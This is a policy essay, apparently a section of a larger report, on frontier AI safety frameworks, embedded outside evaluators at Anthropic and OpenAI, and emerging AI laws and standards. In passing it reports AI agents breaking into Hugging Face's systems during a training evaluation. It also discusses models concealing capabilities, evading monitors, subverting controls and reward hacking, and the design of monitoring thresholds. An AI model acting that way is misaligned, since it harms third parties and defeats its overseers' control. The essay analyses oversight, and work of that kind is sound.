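A reviewer also needs to know what the company promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

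The researchers also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

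Stelling and colleagues conclude that a company could score much higher within current constraints, because at least one company has already made each of these commitments. The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because the best of twelve scores is likely to include an error in the company's favor. If every company deserved exactly 20% on every criterion, and scoring errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the ceiling would still be about 36%. But errors of that size wouldn't explain the 75% ceiling in governance, where companies can copy well-established practices from other industries.

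For a reviewer, the study's most important finding is that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. Stelling and colleagues found that such vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. For example, a company that promised only to "consider" a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

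#### Do the criteria favour fixed rules?

The scores partly reflect the researchers' choice of benchmark. The researchers worked at SaferAI and took their benchmark from the framework by Campos and colleagues, also of SaferAI, so they give a company credit for fixing in advance how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will use and when it will pause. A company that assessed each model very well but fixed little beforehand would lose many points. The low median is therefore not independent evidence that fixed rules make training safer.

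Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for preferring commitments made in advance: the harm could be irreversible, dangerous abilities could arrive before safeguards are ready, and a model might conceal what it can do. Someone who prefers case-by-case judgement could accept all three and still doubt that the people drafting commitments today know which safeguards to specify.

Other criteria don't require a company to fix anything in advance. A company that relies entirely on judgement can still appoint an executive risk officer, involve internal auditors and search for risks that nobody has listed. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks. These results are stronger evidence against flexible assessment than the low scores for stating acceptable risk,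 because a company that leaves more to its own judgement has a greater need for people who can challenge it.

The researchers acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can point to the specific score. Anthropic replaced its policy two months after the study appeared, so its score of 34% doesn't apply to the current policy.

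The latest edition of METR's comparison of the same twelve companies, from December 2025, gives a much more favourable impression. It records whether each framework contains each of nine elements, and 89 of the 108 entries (82%) are positive. For example, all twelve frameworks include some form of accountability, although the median score for governance in the SaferAI study was only 20%. The results are compatible because METR counts a general intention to involve a board or a third party, while SaferAI looks for details such as who can veto a decision.

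Only seven of the twelve companies say they intend to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, making this the least common of the elements METR lists. If a company hasn't promised to do this, a reviewer who finds its tests weak can criticise them but can't say the company broke a commitment.

### Reviewers inside the company

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator can't learn about these by querying the model.

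An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that these assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. It also recommends that they cover at least how the company monitors its own AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the company's models.

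Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed practical difficulties with outside review. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for the pilot, which found weaknesses in the company's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell how much was missing.

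In the other review, three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Giving reviewers access to more records doesn't help much unless they also have time to read them.

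#### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

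NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms. Two of OpenAI's assessors published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
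| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed models, checkpoints, code and training data | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved | With researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
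| What assessors can say about removals | They can dispute them publicly without revealing the content | They can explain how removals affect their conclusions | They can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it isn't technically feasible. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

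Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction particularly affects reviews of judgement, because a conversation may be the only evidence of why managers overruled a warning, whereas a reviewer can often confirm a test score from the records.

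METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misaligned behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the review is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR may also review the company's monitoring, if the scope can be agreed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

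Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. It can't publish its findings on internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, so readers can see some of the limits on its work.

#### Does OpenAI's access match Altman's pledge?

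Transluce states that its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the outside assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She told NPR that employees help reviewers discover what they have overlooked (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

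OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a company that relies on case-by-case decisions, this is a larger gap than the missing Slack access, because the assessors may learn a lot about how its models behave without finding out whether the people in charge followed their own procedures when they let training continue.

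He also reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. He says all three consider the new terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

Anthropic's terms for METR are considerably better for checking a developer's judgement, but they cover only one evaluator. The company sorts outside reviewers into three tiers, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

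Both companies also choose who reviews them. METR accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more commercial. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each of the two firms expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic admits that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. A reviewer that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

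### A disputed threshold at Anthropic

A METR report of 5 November 2026 shows the value deep access can add, and how much of it can be lost to redaction. The investigation behind it began before METR's embedded work at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR interviewed staff and had access from 12 August to 29 October to data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

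METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

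These estimates are directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which a model can meet if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly linked to automation. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of the METR investigators, who concluded from their report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's figures don't settle the question. The estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, but a doubling is well within the range of uncertainty. If the rule applied whenever Anthropic couldn't rule out a doubling, it would clearly apply here. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. There would be much less room for disagreement if the threshold had specified the index, the baseline and how to treat uncertainty.

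An outsider couldn't have reached METR's estimate from public models alone. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed.

But readers can't fully check METR's estimate either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing what was driving the speed-up could give other developers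 "a roadmap" for going faster.

That is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a second qualified reviewer. Anthropic could let another team, bound by the same confidentiality, read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. For now, McCandlish has promised that Anthropic itself will analyze where it stands against its own policy.

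## Putting milestones and judgement into laws and shared standards

Anthropic wrote the threshold that METR's figures put in doubt, and Anthropic will also decide whether it has crossed that threshold. A legislature or a standards body could take over either task, but the main frontier AI laws at the end of 2026 leave each company to set its own capability milestones and decide whether it has crossed them. The laws determine which companies have duties and what those companies must write down.

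### What the laws fix

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will pass it. Since developers plan their compute in advance, this duty can begin before training starts. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute.

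The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 describes in more detail how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer must set *trigger points* for running quick evaluations during a model's life. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development or the access people have to the model. For each systemic risk, it must normally also define measurable *risk tiers* based on capabilities, including at least one higher than any the model has reached. The developer describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It may continue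 development only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it set beforehand.

The Code therefore requires developers to set milestones in advance but doesn't specify where those milestones should fall. One company could run its quick evaluations at every doubling of compute and another at every tenfold increase, and both would comply if the Commission's AI Office accepted their reasons.

It is less clear how far these duties apply during training. The Code covers a model's whole life, but the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The two are compatible if the developer later sells the model in Europe, because it will have to show how it handled the risks during development. The Act probably does not cover research models that nobody intends to release, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack.

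California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains which thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they manage risks from internal use. The law doesn't set those capability thresholds or give the state power to approve or stop a training run.

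Under the law, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty. This makes its commitments legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to use the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. A company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that prohibition. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and California laws as transparency measures and reports that Anthropic backed all three.

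| Instrument | Fixed in the text | Left to the developer | Reach into training | Who can revise it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP; notice within two weeks | How to assess and reduce risk | Models that the developer puts on the EU market | The Commission can change the compute figure; most other changes need legislation | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
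| EU Code of Practice | The duty to set trigger points and acceptance criteria | Where to set them; whether a risk is acceptable | Evaluations throughout a model's life | The AI Office, working with companies and experts | No penalty of its own; the developer must show in another way that it complies with the Act |
| California's act | 10^26 operations; incident reports within 15 days | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Security of unreleased weights; risks from internal use | The legislature; each developer revises its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
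| New York's act | 10^26 operations; incident reports within 72 hours | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Much the same as California's | The legislature; a new state office can add rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is subject to duties in Europe but not in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, warns that seemingly small disagreements about definitions and scope can be serious obstacles to legislation.

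Lawsuits may also bring model training before the courts. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing the July attack and alleging that the company had knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Mowshowitz reports that Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. In such cases, a judge may have to decide what care a developer should have taken, often after the harm has happened.

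### What a compliance document looks like

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the Californian law and the EU Code. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. Before deployment, the company runs tests that approximate whether a model has reached the next tier, and compares the results with preset performance levels. A model that stays below those levels may be judged not to have reached the tier, but one that exceeds them has not necessarily reached it. Staff decide whether it has by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

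OpenAI describes its thresholds for cyberattacks as measurable, but defines the tiers in words, much as its Preparedness Framework does. The highest tier for loss of control covers a model so stealthy that monitoring it and its written reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". OpenAI wrote this monitorability milestone six months before it proposed monitorability as an industry-wide condition. But except for those on AI self-improvement, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

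The document only partly covers training. Risk assessment "may" take place during development, and the processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model. The company also records why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. A regulator could use this record, because an inspector can check whether such a condition has occurred without first agreeing with OpenAI about the overall risk.

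Alongside this document, OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The duty to halt development at the Critical level is in that framework. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents, and Mowshowitz complains that the company has shown it will write one submission for the law and another "for real". Californian penalties probably apply to the legal document, so companies can drop the stricter promises in the voluntary one as easily as they could before the law.

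### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes two principles for shared standards. One would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The other would set a series of capability thresholds that a developer may pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations", would help define the thresholds. The evidence for the first threshold should concern how well models can be monitored, because they have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

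OpenAI gives no number for any threshold, and Infocom notes that the company does not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. OpenAI also accepts that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

One missing detail is how the two principles fit together. People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so perplexity doesn't show how a model's general intelligence compares with a person's. Perplexity could mark a point at which developers must stop and produce evidence, but a limit based on human intelligence would need another measure.

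The monitorability condition also needs at least two numbers: a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day, 100 of which are violations. A monitor that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will produce 95 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. If it wrongly flags only 0.01%, there will be about 100 false alerts, and staff could read them all. Both monitors would pass a test of detection rate alone, and so would one that flagged every action.

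OpenAI was more specific about enforcement three years earlier. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a capability or compute threshold and restrict its deployment. It also suggested limiting how much frontier capabilities grow each year. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiqued a more recent OpenAI policy framework and found its measurement methods, threshold definitions and plans for the institutions that would assess models much less developed than its treatment of preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The November text doesn't close those gaps.

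### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic put forward legislation in three stages. In June, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) conceded that evaluating and governing frontier AI is a young discipline and that the company was more confident about some parts of the plan than others. In October, the press obtained a draft bill that the company had shown to a few congressional offices. On 30 November, a few hours before OpenAI's post appeared, Amodei published five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety.

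Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, gives the terms of the October draft. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on a conservative opinion site, has the most detailed summary of the November principles.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would justify blocking a model | Unacceptable risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Capability above a set threshold without the required safeguards, or another unacceptable risk |
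| Who would block it | A government agency | A federal court, at the request of the Commerce Department | A government agency, which would also set the thresholds and requirements |
| What they could block | Deployment | Operation of the model | Training, internal use or release |
| State laws | Full authority for states unless there is a strong federal law | Federal law overrides some of them | A federal minimum that states can exceed |

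The October draft would have helped little during training. An outside evaluator that found a serious danger would have had up to 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then go to court. In July, OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face about three days after regaining internet access, so the notice period alone could have taken up all of that time. An "imminent" danger also leaves no time to build better safeguards, and a milestone is supposed to allow that time.

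The November version drops the imminence requirement. An agency, perhaps the AI safety body within the US standards institute NIST, would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required for each, and could block training that exceeded a threshold without those measures in place. Amodei prefers this to a direct cap on compute. The developer would have to complete a risk assessment before training began. These are the first proposals from Anthropic in which someone other than the developer both sets the milestone and judges whether the developer has met it.

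The weak point is the gap between what the essay recommends and what the bill would do. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the October draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*). After the November essay, he objected that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported attempted none of what Amodei was now recommending, and he predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

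Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had already offered a more innocent explanation. In his statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Bullock suggests a fair test in which someone else writes the strong bill the essay describes, and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports that bill.

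### The competition problem

OpenAI paused in September without knowing its rivals' standards, and a simple game shows why that matters. Developers A and B each choose between caution and racing, and each prefers caution only if the other is cautious too. The values are invented, with higher values being better and A's result listed first.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
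| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 from caution and 3 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from caution and 2 from racing. Both developers would be better off if both were cautious, but neither can get there alone. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, then caution is A's better choice when:

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

A therefore races unless it is more than 67% sure of B, even though it would rather not.

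A common milestone that outsiders can verify changes this in two ways. A would discover early that B had not stopped, and could resume training before it fell far behind. B would gain less from racing, because its lead would be short. Suppose A's result in that situation rises from 0 to 1.5 and B's falls from 3 to 2.5, with the same changes if the roles are reversed. The condition becomes:

4p + 1.5(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or p > 1/4

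A now needs to be only 25% sure. Nobody has punished anyone or changed what either developer wants.

The milestone has to be verifiable and the same for all developers. If developer A stops at a certain perplexity while developer B uses its own verbal description, A can't tell whether B is breaking its commitment or just hasn't reached its threshold. The EU and state laws leave this problem largely unsolved because they require each developer to have thresholds but allow the thresholds to differ.

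Verification is not enough if a developer prefers winning the race to both developers being cautious. If racing against a cautious rival were worth 5 instead of 3, and mutual caution were still worth 4, each developer would race even if it were certain that the other would be cautious. A penalty could restore caution if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty were greater than 1, the difference between 5 and 4. If outsiders detected half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 2.

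Existing penalties differ greatly by this standard. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million, California's maximum penalty, in less than 11 minutes. The EU's 3% fine would cost it $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue, which a company might still accept for a large enough lead.

#### Agreements between companies

Developers can't simply agree to slow down, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz argues that the antitrust problem disappears if companies agree to something in response to a law or a lawsuit. If he is right, a law that only permitted developers to adopt a common limit would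 still be useful.

In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws urged developers to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing, without waiting for a new law. They think coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, which implies that they don't consider their own laws sufficient.

The main agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed in September. The Accord relies on self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. OpenAI's Sam Altman noted that developers had agreed under the Accord to establish safety standards, and he thought discussing perplexity could help.

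Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could do the technical work that a common milestone requires, such as keeping a confidential test text, settling how to count tokens and attempts, and defining what a monitor must detect. But it is harder for three competitors to punish one another for ignoring a definition than to write one, and they might be tempted to choose a threshold that none of them expects to reach soon. The plan would be more convincing if the body had outside members and a regulator could adopt its standards into law.

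#### Those who oppose binding limits

Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. He argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he may face more resistance after the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections.

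Hot Air develops the argument about China. American law would bind only American developers, while Chinese companies released new models almost monthly in 2026, one of them just behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. In the game, this adds a third player whom neither A nor B can verify. Amodei would preserve the American lead with stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so that developers have time to be careful. His approach depends on the size of the lead, which is disputed.

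But many of the reasons for rules about training don't depend on the race with China. When agents break into another company's systems during an evaluation, the victim suffers the same harm whatever Chinese developers are doing. The objection about China is strongest against long pauses and weakest against requirements such as secure sandboxes and working alarms, which take less time.

The Hot Air column also suggests that Anthropic wants rules its own associates would administer, since few people outside the industry and the organisations it funds have the necessary expertise. The column makes this point with a good deal of personal innuendo, but independent experts are indeed scarce. Government evaluators and public funding would help more than abandoning outside review.

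Another complaint, which appears in Hot Air, is that Anthropic's draft defines frontier models by 10^25 FLOP, although today's leading models use around 10^27. A threshold at 1% of that compute could cover many models that pose little new danger. But Anthropic's June framework would have excluded small companies because, according to Quartz (2026), it applied only to developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

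Other critics want stricter limits. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams). A ban would avoid negotiations over evidence, but its drafters would still need a milestone to define which models it covers.

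### Combining fixed and flexible parts

All these instruments mix fixed requirements with judgement. One way to combine them is to set a fixed trigger, after which the developer has to make an open-ended argument. In the EU AI Act, the trigger is 10^25 FLOP, and the developer can argue that its model is an exception or else has to justify how it handles the risks. OpenAI's November proposal has the same structure, with capability thresholds as the trigger and a demonstration of monitorability as the first argument. The trigger guarantees that the developer makes an argument, but not that anyone judges it strictly, so much depends on who the judge is. The Act specifies this, while OpenAI's proposal leaves it open.

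Another design sets a fixed minimum and lets someone demand more. The deadlines for reporting incidents in California and New York are minimums, since a developer may always report sooner. Under Amodei's waiting period before new models help build others, a regulator could substantially lengthen the initial 60 to 90 days. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him calling the wait a "control rod".

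Amodei would apply the same idea to states and courts. States could exceed the federal minimum, and a developer that complied with the law would still be liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care (Mowshowitz). Such liability is a useful protection against outdated rules. If a statute required a monitor that later models could easily evade, a company that relied on it anyway might still have to pay for the damage. But liability can't prevent a first disaster, and a company may be unable to pay for a very large one.

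The third design starts with principles and later turns them into rules, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. The EU has gone furthest in this direction, moving from a general duty in the Act to more specific commitments in the Code. New York's new office could do something similar. Anthropic's June framework would have moved its trigger from compute to capabilities over time, with a review of the criteria at least once a year. Because a more relevant rule would replace the crude one, the developer would always have a fixed trigger.

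Case-by-case judgements won't turn into fixed rules by themselves, so a law could require the regulator to publish a summary of each safety argument it accepts or rejects, and to turn recurring requirements into minimums by a set date. Some requirements are ready now, such as a ban on live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI already has this ban, and an inspector could check whether other developers do too. A standard for monitorability needs more work, because there is no agreed detection rate, false-alarm rate or set of violations to test against. Until there is, developers could argue to a regulator that their models can be monitored well enough, with training on hold by default.
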